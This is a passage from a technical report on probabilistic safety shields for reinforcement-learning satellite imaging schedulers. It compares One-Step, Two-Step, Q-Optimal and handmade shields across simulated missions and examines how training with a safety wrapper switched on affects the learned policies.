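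The next step was to find out where each action leads. For each state and each action, they ran 10,000 Basilisk simulations. Every simulation started with the three quantities somewhere inside the state's bands and with other conditions, such as the satellite's orientation, set at random. The transition probability is the fraction of runs that end in each state:

T(*s′*|*s*, *a*) = (runs of action *a* from state *s* that end in *s′*) / 10,000.

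If 300 of the 10,000 imaging runs from a given state end with the charge below 20%, imaging has a 3% risk in that state in the model. At 10,000 runs for each pairing of 100 states and four modes, the whole model takes 4 million simulations. If each simulation covers one three-minute action, they add up to about 23 years of simulated flight.

In an MDP, the current state and action must determine the probabilities of the next state. The three chosen quantities are not enough, because how fast the satellite will be turning in three minutes also depends on how far it is now from the direction in which it should point, which the model leaves out. Averaging over random orientations deals with this by giving each transition a single probability. But that probability describes a randomly oriented satellite, whereas one that has just photographed a target has its camera pointed at the ground and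 perhaps its solar panels at a poor angle to the Sun.

### Three shields from one model

All three shields use action replacement, the same model and the same threshold *p*, which Reed and colleagues set at 5%. *B* now stands for the set of states in which a limit is broken.

The One-Step shield adds up the probabilities of breaking a limit with the very next action. It allows *a* in state *s* if

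Σ T(*s′*|*s*, *a*) < *p*, summed over the states *s′* in *B*.

This guarantees that the satellite stays within its limits for one step with a probability of at least 1 − *p*. The guarantee does not cover later steps, and the action may lead to a state where every option is dangerous.

The Two-Step shield rules out such dead ends. Its algorithm maintains a growing set U of states to avoid:

1. Start with U = *B*.
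2. In each state *s*, allow the actions for which Σ T(*s′*|*s*, *a*) < *p*, now summed over the states *s′* in U.
3. Add to U every state in which no action qualifies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until U stops growing.

An allowed action then probably leads to a state that also has an allowed action. Reed and colleagues describe the guarantee as safety for two consecutive steps, with probability at least 1 − *p* at each. The method does slightly more than its name suggests, because the loop continues until every state outside U has an action that will probably keep the satellite outside U.

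The Q-Optimal shield measures risk over a longer horizon of *N* steps. It starts from the smallest achievable probability of breaking a limit within *n* steps:

V*ₙ*(*s*) = min over *a* of Σ T(*s′*|*s*, *a*) V*ₙ*₋₁(*s′*),

where V*ₙ* is always 1 in *B*, and V₀ is 0 everywhere else. This is one minus the survival probability that Harris and Schaub's solver maximized in 2020. Writing V for the result at the full horizon, the shield allows *a* if

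Σ T(*s′*|*s*, *a*) V(*s′*) < *p*.

The guarantee is that, after an allowed action, the satellite can still keep its risk over the horizon below *p* by always choosing the safest action from then on.

When no action qualifies, the Q-Optimal shield takes the action with the smallest long-run risk. For a satellite in an unsafe state, the other two shields choose the action most likely to return it to a safe one. One-Step can also run out of qualifying actions while the satellite is still within both limits, and the natural extension is to apply the same rule there.

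A small invented model shows how the shields can differ. The battery is high, low or below its limit. When the battery is high, charging keeps it high, and taking an image leaves it low one time in ten. When it is low, taking an image drops it below the limit one time in five, while charging either restores it to high or fails and drops it below the limit. The table shows whether each shield allows an image when the battery is high, depending on how often charging from low fails.

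| Shield | Charging fails 1% of the time | 6% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | allows the image | allows | allows |
| Two-Step | allows | blocks | blocks |
| Q-Optimal | allows | allows | blocks |

One-Step allows the image in every case, because taking the image cannot itself break the limit. Two-Step treats "low" as a state to avoid if charging from it fails at least 5% of the time, and a 10% chance of landing there is then too high. Q-Optimal multiplies the two risks, giving 0.6% in the middle column and 6% in the last.

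### Why the threshold is not zero

The shields of 2018 allowed no risk. Reed and colleagues report that such a rule never produced a safe action in their model. A likely reason is that each unsafe state makes the states that can lead to it unsafe too. Suppose the lowest safe band covers charges from 20% to 40%. Some of the 10,000 charging runs from that band start just above 20% and in eclipse, so they end below the limit. Under a zero-risk rule, a single such run makes charging unsafe in that state, and the other actions are no better, so the satellite must never enter the band. But some runs from the next band up drop into it whatever the satellite does, so that band is also unsafe, and eventually no safe state is left. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* reports the same outcome for a more elaborate model when the requirement was to stay safe for all time.

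This also limits the Q-Optimal shield to a finite horizon. If every state carries some risk of a violation within a fixed number of steps, whatever the satellite does, then a violation is certain in the long run. Over an unlimited horizon, V would equal 1 everywhere and no action would qualify.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, which introduced shields that tolerate some risk. They used a horizon of ten steps to protect a learner playing Pac-Man, and their results show the drawback of a short horizon. With one ghost in the maze, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, because the ghosts could surround the player in ways that the shield did not prevent by looking ten steps ahead.

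Their relative threshold compares each action's risk with that of the safest available action, so at least one action always qualifies. If a satellite's safest action carries a 10% risk, this rule still permits at least that action, whereas the absolute 5% threshold permits none and the shield selects the action instead.

### What a 5% threshold guarantees

The threshold applies to each decision separately. A satellite that took a 5% risk at each of 90 decisions would have only about a 1% chance of staying within every limit. To keep the total risk over 90 decisions to 5%, the threshold per decision would have to be about 0.06%. A violation that rare would occur about six times in 10,000 simulations, so the estimate would be rough.

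The problem remains when the shield looks further ahead. In the middle column of the example, Q-Optimal allows each image because the risk is only 0.6%. If the policy proposes an image whenever the battery is high, and the shield requires charging whenever it is low, the risk over 90 decisions is about 39%. Each check assumes that the satellite will behave as safely as possible afterwards, but the policy then proposes another image. Jansen and colleagues warned in 2018 that a sequence of bad choices can still make a violation very likely.

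*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses nearly the same rule as Q-Optimal and attributes the weakness to a lack of memory. The shield decides from the current state alone and does not account for the risk that the satellite has already taken.

A shield with memory can bound the total risk over a run. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) give the policy a risk budget. If 5% is left and an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, the policy might assign 7% to one state and 3% to the other, since the average is still 5%. It cannot assign a state less than the smallest risk achievable from there. Once the budget is down to that minimum, the policy can take only the safest actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this keeps the total risk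 below the chosen limit, provided that the transition probabilities are known.

Any such shield has to give up something that the 2018 shields had. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always both keep the total risk within a limit and leave every sufficiently safe policy alone. The paper's example can be adapted to a satellite. After some manoeuvre, the satellite is equally likely to be in state 1 or state 2, and in each it can take either a harmless action or a fatal one. The rule is that the chance of losing it must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the two states obeys the rule, but a policy that takes it in both always loses the satellite. When the satellite is in state 1, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in state 2. If the shield allows the fatal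 action in both states, the total risk can reach 100%, and if it blocks the action in either, it interferes with a policy that obeyed the rule.

Reed and colleagues' stated goal was to limit the probability of ever violating the safety formula. Their three shields instead limit the risk of each decision, so the total risk in their tests has to be measured.

### The five-image task

They trained two policies without a shield, one on the task formula alone and one on the task and safety formulas together, using a tiny network with two hidden layers of ten nodes. Each policy then flew 1,000 simulated runs with no shield and 1,000 with each of the three shields. Each run had a random low orbit, random targets and 90 decisions, one every three minutes, and lasted about three orbits. "Limit broken" in the table means charge fell below 20% or wheel speed rose above 80% at some point. Breaking a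 limit does not by itself disable the spacecraft, so the table counts failures separately. The last two columns give the average number of activations per 90 decisions.

| Policy trained on | Shield | Task completed | Limit broken | Spacecraft failed | Activations, task completed | Activations, task missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | none | 92.7% | 55.3% | 10.9% | – | – |
| Task only | One-Step | 79.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 13.6 | 29.2 |
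| Task only | Two-Step | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0% | 13.2 | 28.5 |
| Task only | Q-Optimal | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0% | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Task and safety | none | 90.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% | – | – |
| Task and safety | One-Step | 85.9% | 0.6% | 0% | 3.7 | 11.1 |
| Task and safety | Two-Step | 86.2% | 0.9% | 0% | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| Task and safety | Q-Optimal | 85.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 3.8 | 11.2 |

The shields practically eliminated violations, and no shielded satellite failed. Shielding reduced task success by 11 to 14 percentage points for the task-only policy and by 5 to 6 points for the policy that had also trained on safety. The shields overrode 18 to 19% of the task-only policy's decisions and about 5% of the other policy's.

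"Task completed" covers only the task formula, so a satellite that took its five images but ran its battery down to 15% counts as a success. The stated mission was to satisfy both formulas. The unshielded task-only policy did so in at most 44.7% of its runs, because it broke a limit in the other 55.3%. With the One-Step shield, it did so in at least 78.8%.

The shield's effect is less clear for the policy trained on both formulas. Without a shield, the policy satisfied both in between 79.2% and 88.3% of runs, depending on how many of the runs that broke a limit also completed the task. With a shield, it satisfied both in about 85 or 86% of runs, so the shield may have helped or hurt slightly.

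Reed and colleagues also trained policies with each shield switched on and then tested them with the same shield:

| Policy trained on | Shield in training and test | Task completed | Limit broken | Spacecraft failed | Activations, task completed | Activations, task missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | One-Step | 64.8% | 0.8% | 0% | 44.0 | 60.6 |
| Task only | Two-Step | 61.6% | 1.0% | 0% | 41.4 | 59.9 |
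| Task only | Q-Optimal | 63.2% | 0.5% | 0% | 44.2 | 61.0 |
| Task and safety | One-Step | 74.9% | 0.6% | 0% | 48.6 | 66.8 |
| Task and safety | Two-Step | 72.6% | 1.2% | 0% | 47.1 | 64.0 |
| Task and safety | Q-Optimal | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 49.1 | 66.9 |

These policies completed fewer tasks, and the shield overrode 54 to 60% of their decisions. Reed and colleagues attributed this to policies learning to rely on the shield's corrections, which carried no penalty in training. They concluded that it was best to train on both formulas without a shield and add the shield afterwards.

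### Did the activations cause the missed tasks?

In every row, runs that missed the task had more activations than runs that completed it. For the policy trained on both formulas, the averages were about 11 and 4. This difference does not establish that the seven extra activations caused the satellite to miss its fifth image.

Part of the link must be causal. The same policy completed 90.9% of its tasks without a shield and 85 to 86% with one. The shield was the only deliberate difference, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large with 1,000 runs on each side.

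But most of the missed tasks probably have another explanation. This policy missed the task in 141 of its 1,000 runs with the One-Step shield, and in 91 with no shield. If the shield did not turn many of those 91 misses into successes, nearly two-thirds of the misses would have happened anyway. Some runs are harder, such as those where the targets are far apart and the satellite has to make larger turns, which use more energy and put more demand on the wheels. The satellite then gets fewer images and comes closer to its limits, so the run has both a missed task and many activations, even if no activation prevented an image.

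The task-only policy, by contrast, missed 73 tasks without a shield and 208 with One-Step, so the shield accounts for most of its misses. This is consistent with the shield overriding it more than three times as often.

The policies trained under a shield also show that the number of activations does not reliably indicate how much imaging a satellite loses. When these policies completed the task, the shield had overridden 41 to 49 of their 90 decisions. A satellite can take five images in three orbits with half of its commands replaced if the replacements come when it has no useful image to take.

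Paired runs, with and without the shield, would separate the two causes.

### Why three guarantees gave nearly equal results

With the same policy, the three shields differed in task success by at most 2.8 percentage points, which chance could easily produce with 1,000 runs each. Their activation counts differed by about one at most.

One-Step and Two-Step may have been the same shield. The Two-Step algorithm begins with the One-Step rule and changes it only if some state within the limits has no action with a risk below 5%. If charging or desaturation has a risk below 5% in every state within the limits, the set U never grows, and both shields allow the same actions. The first column of the invented example shows such a case.

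Reed and colleagues blame the safety MDP, whose transition probabilities they consider overly conservative. For example, suppose the wheels are spinning at 75% of their maximum speed. A turn in one direction would push them past 80%, and a turn in the opposite direction would slow them down. The model records how fast the wheels are spinning but not in which direction, so it averages the two cases and might give both turns a 50% risk. All three shields would then block both, including the turn that would have made the satellite safer. The shields can disagree only about actions with moderate risks, and there will be few of those if the model rates most actions as either clearly dangerous or nearly harmless.

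The shields did differ in total violations. Over 4,000 runs per shield, satellites broke a limit in 13 runs with Q-Optimal, 24 with One-Step and 37 with Two-Step. The gap between Q-Optimal and Two-Step is too large to be chance, although half of these runs used policies trained under the shield being tested. Q-Optimal has the longest horizon, so its better result is unsurprising. The practical difference is tiny, since even in the worst row only 1.2% of runs broke a limit. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub later ran the same three shields over 90 orbits and again found little difference between them and suspected conservatism.

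### A guarantee about the model

These violation rates are low because the model's simplifications tended to make it overestimate danger. The formal guarantee alone would have permitted far higher rates. The same simplifications can also make a model underestimate danger.

If an imaging action uses 0.8% of the battery's capacity, 4% of simulations that start at random points in the 20% to 40% charge band end below the 20% limit. The model therefore assigns imaging a 4% risk everywhere in the band, and the One-Step shield allows it. A real satellite that enters the band at 40% and keeps imaging stays within the limit for 25 images and breaks it on the 26th, but the shield allows all 26. If each image used 1.2% instead, the modeled risk would be 6%, and the shield would block images even at 39%, where taking one would be safe.

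Narrower bands would help, but halving their width for all three quantities would increase the number of states from 100 to 800 and the number of simulations from 4 million to 32 million. Running more simulations with the current bands would not help, because with 10,000 runs the sampling error on a 5% risk is already only about 0.4 percentage points either way.

Reed and colleagues tested the shields in Basilisk, the simulator that had also supplied the transition probabilities. If Basilisk underestimates how fast an ageing battery drains, the shield and its test will contain the same error, so the test will not reveal it. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold for the safety MDP and that its probabilities come from a simulator. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* addresses this problem by learning upper and lower bounds on each transition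 probability from data.

How to choose the three quantities also remains an open problem. Reed, Luca Laurenti and Morteza Lahijanian have since worked on a method that uses a neural network to compress a large system into a few quantities, with a proof that the smaller model still contains every behaviour of the original. They demonstrated it on several systems, including a 26-dimensional one controlled by a neural network.

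## Ninety-orbit imaging tests of policies trained on three orbits, 2025

The missions in Reed and colleagues' tests lasted about three orbits, which left little time to make up for images that a shield interrupted. In April 2025, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub published tests of policies trained on three-orbit missions. They ran the policies for 90 orbits, or nearly six days, with and without shields, to measure the effect on imaging. An earlier paper by Quevedo Mantovani, Nagano and Schaub, *Reinforcement Learning for Satellite Autonomy Under Different Cloud Coverage Probability Observations*, had left out shields because they can interfere with a policy's actions and performance.

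### The simulated mission

The satellite orbits at 500 km and chooses among 35 actions. It can charge, send data to a ground station, desaturate its wheels, or photograph any of the next 32 targets on its list. Each mission starts with between 1,000 and 10,000 requests, each with a priority between 0 and 1. Only the first image of a target earns a reward, which equals the target's priority. Sending data down earns no reward, but a satellite with full storage cannot take more images.

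The targets were spread evenly over the globe in half of the tests and placed at populous cities in the other half, which left them in clusters separated by empty ocean. The policies had been trained on a third layout, called "Swiss cheese", which is an even spread with up to fifteen regions left empty.

An imaging action ends when the satellite takes the image, when the target passes out of reach, or after five minutes. Charging and desaturation actions each last one minute. The shield checks the satellite every 60 seconds, so it can interrupt a slew that has become dangerous. A run ends early only if the battery is empty or a wheel exceeds its maximum speed. Reed and colleagues set stricter limits of 20% charge and 80% wheel speed.

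The paper gives the battery's capacity as 160 watt-seconds. The satellite always draws at least 20 W, which would drain it in eight seconds, so this is probably a misprint for 160 watt-hours. The example code that the AVS Lab published with the study sets the capacity to 576,000 watt-seconds, which is exactly 160 Wh. The simulator takes capacities in watt-seconds, and its users write them as watt-hours multiplied by 3,600, as Stephenson and Schaub did in *BSK-RL* (2024), the paper that introduced the software. The table may have left out the factor of 3,600. A 160 Wh battery could supply 20 W for eight hours, or about five orbits.

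### Three policies

All three policies trained without a shield and received no penalty for failing. They could still learn to avoid failure, because a failed satellite earns no further reward. The training algorithm also treated the end of the third orbit as an interruption in a continuing mission, which somewhat favored policies that finished with charge in the battery.

The nominal policy trained in the same conditions as the tests. The second, here called the cautious policy, trained with an additional external torque of 0.0001 newton-metres on the satellite. The torque makes the wheels spin faster, which uses more power, so Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub expected this policy to learn wider safety margins.

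The greedy policy was trained on a satellite with such a large battery and such fast wheels that it never needed to protect either. It only takes images and sends down data. On an ordinary satellite, it depends on a shield for all deliberate charging and desaturation, although the panels still collect some energy when they happen to face the Sun.

### The handmade rule

Three of the four shields were the ones that Reed and colleagues had computed from a safety MDP. The fourth was a handmade rule that takes the next eclipse into account, which the shield that Herrmann and Schaub published in 2023 did not. It first estimates how much energy the eclipse will use:

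P*ₑ* = *e_d* × P*_d*,

where *e_d* is the length of the eclipse and P*_d* is the rate at which the satellite uses energy. The charge that the satellite needs now is then

P*ₜ* = P*ₑ* + P_min − *tₑ* × P*_c*,

where P_min is a reserve, *tₑ* is the time until the eclipse starts and P*_c* is the charging rate. If the satellite is in sunlight with less than P*ₜ* in its battery, the rule makes it charge.

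This is the eclipse threshold from the start of the report, with energy measured as a fraction of the battery and time in orbits. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub set the reserve to 25% and both rates to one full battery per orbit. For a 95-minute orbit with 35 minutes of shadow, P*ₑ* is 37% of the battery, and the threshold changes as follows:

| Minutes to shadow | Threshold from the formula | Threshold with a 25% floor |
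|---|---|---|
| 60 | −1% | 25% |
| 45 | 14% | 25% |
| 35 | 25% | 25% |
| 15 | 46% | 46% |
| 0 | 62% | 62% |

The last column follows the AVS Lab's code, which keeps the threshold at or above the reserve. Without that floor, the printed formula would allow a satellite that has just come into sunlight to run its battery flat. Stephenson and colleagues also include the floor in their version of the rule, and they describe the two rates as worst-case estimates. The consumption estimate is certainly generous. A steady 20 W for 35 minutes uses about 12 Wh, or 7% of the battery, and the rule reserves five times as much to cover the wheels, the camera and anything else.

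The rule also forces desaturation when any wheel is above 70% of its maximum speed. If the battery is low as well, charging comes first. Herrmann and Schaub's shield put desaturation first, but their satellite faced the Sun while it desaturated. This satellite turns to a fixed orientation in space to fire its thrusters, which may leave its panels at a poor angle to the Sun.

### Survival and activations

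Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub ran 50 simulations for each combination of policy, shield, target layout and number of requests. The activation rate in the table is the fraction of actions that the shield corrected. Where the two layouts gave different rates, the table shows both.

| Policy | Shield | Survived 90 orbits | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | none | 49.8% | – |
| Nominal | One-Step | 100% | 5.6–5.7% |
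| Nominal | Two-Step | 99.8% | 5.7–5.9% |
| Nominal | Q-Optimal | 99.8% | 5.9–6.0% |
| Nominal | Handmade | 99.67% | 1.5–1.6% |
| Cautious | none | 76.67% | – |
| Cautious | the three computed shields | 100% | below 3.7% |
| Cautious | Handmade | 100% | 0.75% |
| Greedy | none | 0% | – |
| Greedy | One-Step | 100% | 37.5% |
| Greedy | Two-Step | 99.83% | 37.5% |
| Greedy | Q-Optimal | 100% | 38.0% |
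| Greedy | Handmade | 99.5% | 26.8% |

Without a shield, the greedy policy's satellite survived for only 2.38 orbits on average. The paper does not report failures from empty batteries and overspeeding wheels separately, but every failure logged in the AVS Lab's short example run was due to an empty battery.

The nominal policy lost half of its unshielded satellites in 90 orbits. If the risk was constant, it was about 0.8% per orbit, and about 2% of three-orbit missions would have failed. The policy would therefore have looked quite safe in a short test. Training would also have produced few failures for it to learn from once it had become this good.

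The shields' survival figures all fit 600 runs per row, which would mean six different numbers of requests. If so, the handmade rule lost 2 of 600 satellites under the nominal policy. A five-year mission is about 310 times as long as these tests, and a constant risk at this level would end nearly two-thirds of such missions unless operators stepped in. The One-Step shield lost none, but 600 runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk of up to 0.5% per 90 orbits, higher than the rate observed for the handmade rule. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub acknowledge that 90 orbits is far shorter than a typical mission.

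The activation rates do not directly give the time lost to overrides. Forced charging runs for one minute at a time, so half an hour of it counts as 30 activations, while a single imaging action can last five minutes. If the greedy policy's own actions took two minutes on average, an activation rate of 38% would mean that the shield was in control 23% of the time. If they took half a minute, the figure would be 55%.

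### Lower reward per orbit, higher total reward

With city targets, the nominal policy earned more total reward with each of the four shields than without one, but less reward per orbit. Reward per orbit is a satellite's total reward divided by the number of orbits it survived, so a satellite that fails in its fifth orbit can score very well on it.

Part of the difference must come from the shields' interruptions, and part comes from the supply of targets. Each request earns a reward only once, and the AVS Lab notes that the number of available targets fell significantly over the 90 orbits. A satellite that fails early has therefore worked only in the orbits when more targets were available.

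An invented example shows how large this effect can be. With 1,000 requests and an average priority of 0.5, the total available reward is about 500. Suppose a satellite with no shield and no resource limits collects 2% of the remaining reward in each orbit. After 5 orbits it has collected 48, or 9.6 per orbit. After 90 orbits it has collected 419, or 4.7 per orbit, which is about half the 5-orbit average even though nothing interrupted the satellite.

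So the fall in reward per orbit overstates the reward lost to the shields, probably most when there are few requests. The rise in total reward hides that loss because it includes the reward satellites gain by continuing to operate.

### Comparing with the survivors

To remove the effect of early failures, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub compared only satellites that completed all 90 orbits, which they call the elite group. Under the nominal policy, the unshielded satellites in this group earned about as much reward as the shielded ones. They concluded that shields have little effect on reward.

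The two groups were selected differently. Nearly every shielded satellite survived, so the shielded group includes almost all of the runs, while the unshielded group includes only the half in which the satellite survived without the shield. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub compared runs with the same number of requests and the same type of layout, which removes some of the difference, but the runs still varied in their orbits, starting charge, wheel speeds and exact target positions.

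This selection could hide a loss of imaging caused by the shield if satellites tend to fail in runs where many targets come into reach in sunlight, because they spend more time aiming the camera and less time charging. The survivors would then come from runs with less available reward. The selection could exaggerate the loss if satellites tend to fail in runs with long eclipses or awkward starting conditions, which would also reduce the imaging that a shielded satellite could do. The table gives invented rewards for both cases, with half of the runs in each group.

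| Unshielded satellites tend to die in | Unshielded survivors | Shielded, in the same runs | Shielded, in the other runs | Shielded, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runs with more reward on offer | 800 | 720 | 880 | 800 |
| runs with less reward on offer | 800 | 800 | 700 | 750 |

In the runs where the satellite did not need the shield, using it loses 80 points in the first row and none in the second. The comparison with survivors instead shows no loss in the first row and a loss of 50 points in the second.

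If the shielded and unshielded satellites started from the same 50 sets of conditions, the data for a fairer, paired comparison already exist. That comparison should include the satellites that died, up until they failed, since the shield probably acts more often in those runs. *Safety and Performance Considerations in Shielded Autonomous Spacecraft Tasking* (Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub, 2026), a follow-up that mainly compares training methods, also reports that shielded satellites did about as well as the best unshielded ones.

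### Better evidence that shields cost little

Comparing the four shields with one another avoids most of this problem, because almost every shielded satellite survived. The computed shields corrected the nominal policy nearly four times as often as the handmade rule, but total rewards were similar. The handmade rule tended to give the highest reward per orbit, so the extra corrections may have reduced the reward, but not by much.

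The satellite's energy budget may explain this. Over 90 orbits, a satellite has to collect roughly as much energy as it uses, whether the policy or the shield controls when it charges. An activation often just brings forward charging that the policy would have needed later. If an overly conservative shield keeps the battery 10 percentage points fuller than necessary, the satellite needs an extra 16 Wh, or 24 minutes of charging at a net gain of 40 W. It needs this extra charging only once in six days, since afterwards it only has to maintain the higher level. It loses more imaging time if the battery is often full while the panels are in sunlight, or if the shield activates at bad times.

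Stephenson and colleagues avoided survivor selection in another way. They compared shielded policies on a satellite with a limited battery to a policy on a satellite with unlimited power, using the same list of requests. The second satellite cannot run out of power, so none of its runs end early and have to be excluded. With city targets, the best shielded policy often came close to this baseline. The remaining gap includes the imaging lost to both the battery limit and the shield, so in those cases both losses must have been small. With evenly spread targets, the shield had to force most of the charging, but even a policy trained without a power limit did nearly as well as those that had learned to manage the battery.

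Interruptions do less harm in the 90-orbit tests than they might on a real mission, because requests never expire. A target that the satellite misses while charging stays on the list, and with six days to work through 1,000 requests, the satellite can often photograph it on a later pass. On a real mission, such a delay could make a picture of a flood or wildfire worthless. The AVS Lab has since changed its tests so that a new target appears whenever the satellite photographs one. This keeps the supply of targets steady, but missed requests still do not expire.

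The second feature is the camera's pointing tolerance, which the paper lists as 28 degrees. Stephenson and colleagues required about 2.3 degrees in a similar simulation. If 28 degrees is not another misprint, the satellite can resume imaging well before it finishes turning back from the Sun. A satellite with a tighter tolerance would lose more imaging time after each override.

### Forced charging over cities

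The greedy policy is the clearest example of shield activations reducing the number of images taken. With a shield, it survived almost as reliably as the other two policies. At 1,000 and 2,000 requests, it earned more total reward than they did under the handmade, One-Step and Two-Step shields, but it fell behind as the number of requests grew.

Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub attribute this to when the greedy policy charges. The policies that learned about safety can choose good moments to charge and to slow their wheels. The greedy policy charges only when the shield forces it to, which may happen over a dense group of targets.

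Suppose a satellite crosses an ocean in sunlight for 20 minutes, with nothing to photograph, and then passes over a coast with 15 cities in reach. A policy that manages its battery can point the panels at the Sun over the ocean and reach the coast with charge to spare. The greedy policy keeps its camera ready for the next target on its list. If it reaches the coast with its battery at the shield's threshold, the shield makes it charge minute by minute while the cities pass below. The greedy policy may need no more charging than the other, but it loses images because it charges while targets are in reach.

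The handmade rule makes this worse when the coast comes shortly before an eclipse, because the threshold rises by about one percentage point per minute over the last 35 minutes of sunlight. None of the four shields accounts for the value of the targets. In Stephenson and colleagues' tests with city targets, the best policy trained with a limited battery always beat the shielded policy trained with unlimited power, which they attribute to charging over oceans and other sparsely populated areas.

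When there are few requests, the satellite misses little by pausing imaging at any given moment, and it can return later for what it missed. A policy that never charges voluntarily may gain a little because it charges no more than the shield requires. That would fit the greedy policy's lead at 1,000 and 2,000 requests, which the paper does not explain.

### What the handmade rule suggests about conservatism

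Under the nominal policy, the handmade rule prevented nearly as many failures as the computed shields with about a quarter of the activations. About half of the satellites failed without a shield, compared with 0.33% under the rule and between 0 and 0.17% under the computed shields. Most of the computed shields' additional activations were therefore unnecessary for surviving the 90 orbits.

Activations that were not needed for survival may still have been needed to enforce the stricter limits for which Reed and colleagues designed the computed shields. A satellite that falls to 10% charge before recovering has broken one of those limits, but it counts as a success in the 2025 tests. If operators want the reserve for emergencies, some of those activations were useful in a way that the survival figures do not reflect. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub nonetheless suspect that the computed shields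 are too conservative.

The handmade rule's advantage probably comes from accounting for eclipse timing, not simply from being more permissive. It forces desaturation at 70% wheel speed and requires 62% charge at the start of a 35-minute eclipse. But it can allow 30% charge early in the sunlit part of an orbit, when there is plenty of time to recharge, and forbid the same charge near the end. The 2024 safety MDP did not include eclipse timing, so a shield computed from it must treat the two situations alike and may even command charging during an eclipse.

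The gap between the shields was smaller with the greedy policy. The handmade rule corrected 26.8% of the policy's actions and the computed shields about 38%, a ratio of 1.4 instead of nearly 4. Most of these activations were unavoidable because the greedy policy never charges or desaturates on its own. When a policy already does both, few activations are unavoidable, so needless ones make up a larger share.

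The handmade rule seems slightly less safe than the computed shields. Assuming 600 runs per row, 5 satellites failed in 1,800 runs under the handmade rule across the three policies, compared with 3 in 5,400 runs under the computed shields together. If all four were equally safe, at least 5 of the 8 failures would occur under the handmade rule only about 3% of the time. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub attribute its failures to edge cases its designers did not consider, but do not identify them. One such case might be a satellite with a low battery and a wheel near its maximum speed. The rule makes the satellite charge first, and the turn towards the Sun could push the wheel over the limit before the next check.

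Adding the time until the next eclipse, divided into five bands, to the safety MDP would probably make the computed shields less conservative, but building the model would take five times as many simulations.

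## Experiments on training a policy with the wrapper switched on

The policies in the 90-orbit tests all trained without a shield. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub chose this because of the 2024 finding that the shield overrode about half the decisions made by policies trained under it. Their follow-up study of August 2026 found that training under a shield can work better than training without one if the policy loses a little reward each time the shield acts.

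### Four ways to train

Engineers can train the policy without a wrapper and add one later. They can also have the wrapper replace unsafe actions during training without signaling the change to the learning algorithm, a method this report calls silent replacement. A variation subtracts a penalty from the reward for each replacement. With masking, the policy can choose only among the actions the wrapper allows.

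The learning algorithm uses a record of each decision, including the action, the reward and the next observation. The four methods record the same event differently. In the earlier eclipse example, the satellite has 46 Wh fifteen minutes before the shadow, which is too little to photograph target A and still get through the eclipse safely. Suppose A has a priority of 0.7, charging earns no reward, the penalty is 0.1, and the policy selects photographing A.

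| Training method | What the satellite does | Action recorded | Reward recorded | Battery three minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | photographs A | photograph A | 0.7 | 46 Wh |
| Silent replacement | charges | photograph A | 0 | 48 Wh |
| Replacement with a penalty | charges | photograph A | −0.1 | 48 Wh |
| Masking | charges | charge | 0 | 48 Wh |

Under silent replacement, the choice to photograph A is recorded as having added 2 Wh to the battery. Let V(*s′*) be the expected reward from the next state onward, and let γ be a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Proposing the image and proposing to charge are then both worth 0 + γV(*s′*), because the satellite charges either way. Training therefore doesn't teach the policy to prefer charging in this state, and proposing images earns more in states where the wrapper allows them. The policy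 may learn to propose images all the time, which works well while the wrapper is on but drains the battery once it is switched off.

The penalty breaks the tie. Proposing the image is now worth −0.1 + γV(*s′*), so proposing to charge is better by 0.1.

In principle, the penalty does not reduce the best imaging reward that a policy can earn. The best policy under silent replacement could be changed to propose the wrapper's action wherever the wrapper would override it. The satellite would behave exactly as before and take the same images, but the wrapper would never act. This requires the fallback to be one of the policy's own actions, as charging and desaturation are, and the wrapper to check only new commands. The shield in the 90-orbit tests did not meet the second condition, because it could interrupt a slew after a minute, and the policy had no action for "slew for a minute, then charge".

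Masking can also create reliance. The AVS Lab's code gives action *a* the probability

π(*a*|*s*) = *mₐ* exp(*lₐ*) / Σ *m_b* exp(*l_b*), summed over all actions *b*,

where *lₐ* is the network's raw score for the action, and *mₐ* is 1 if the shield allows it and 0 if not. When the handmade rule acts, its mask leaves only one of the 35 actions. That action has probability 1 whatever its score, so the update has nothing to adjust, and the network does not learn from that decision to prefer charging. A shield that blocks only some of the actions leaves more to learn.

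Lu and colleagues point out that a mask also needs a fallback for states in which it blocks every action. The AVS Lab's code allows every action in that case, which removes the protection when no safe action is left. This never happens with the handmade rule, because its mask always leaves one action. *Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling on NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory* (2026) solves the problem for a space telescope's scheduler by always allowing the telescope to do nothing for 30 seconds.

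### Docking with the wrapper on and off

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies, removing parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. They had found that earlier comparisons often favored the safe training method, for example by starting it from easier conditions or tuning only its settings. Once they corrected for this, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

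The study covered 88 combinations of task, wrapper, learning algorithm and training method, each trained ten times with different random seeds. One task was to balance a pendulum. In the other two, one in two dimensions and one in three, a spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from another and had to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. The speed limit fell as the spacecraft approached, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres.

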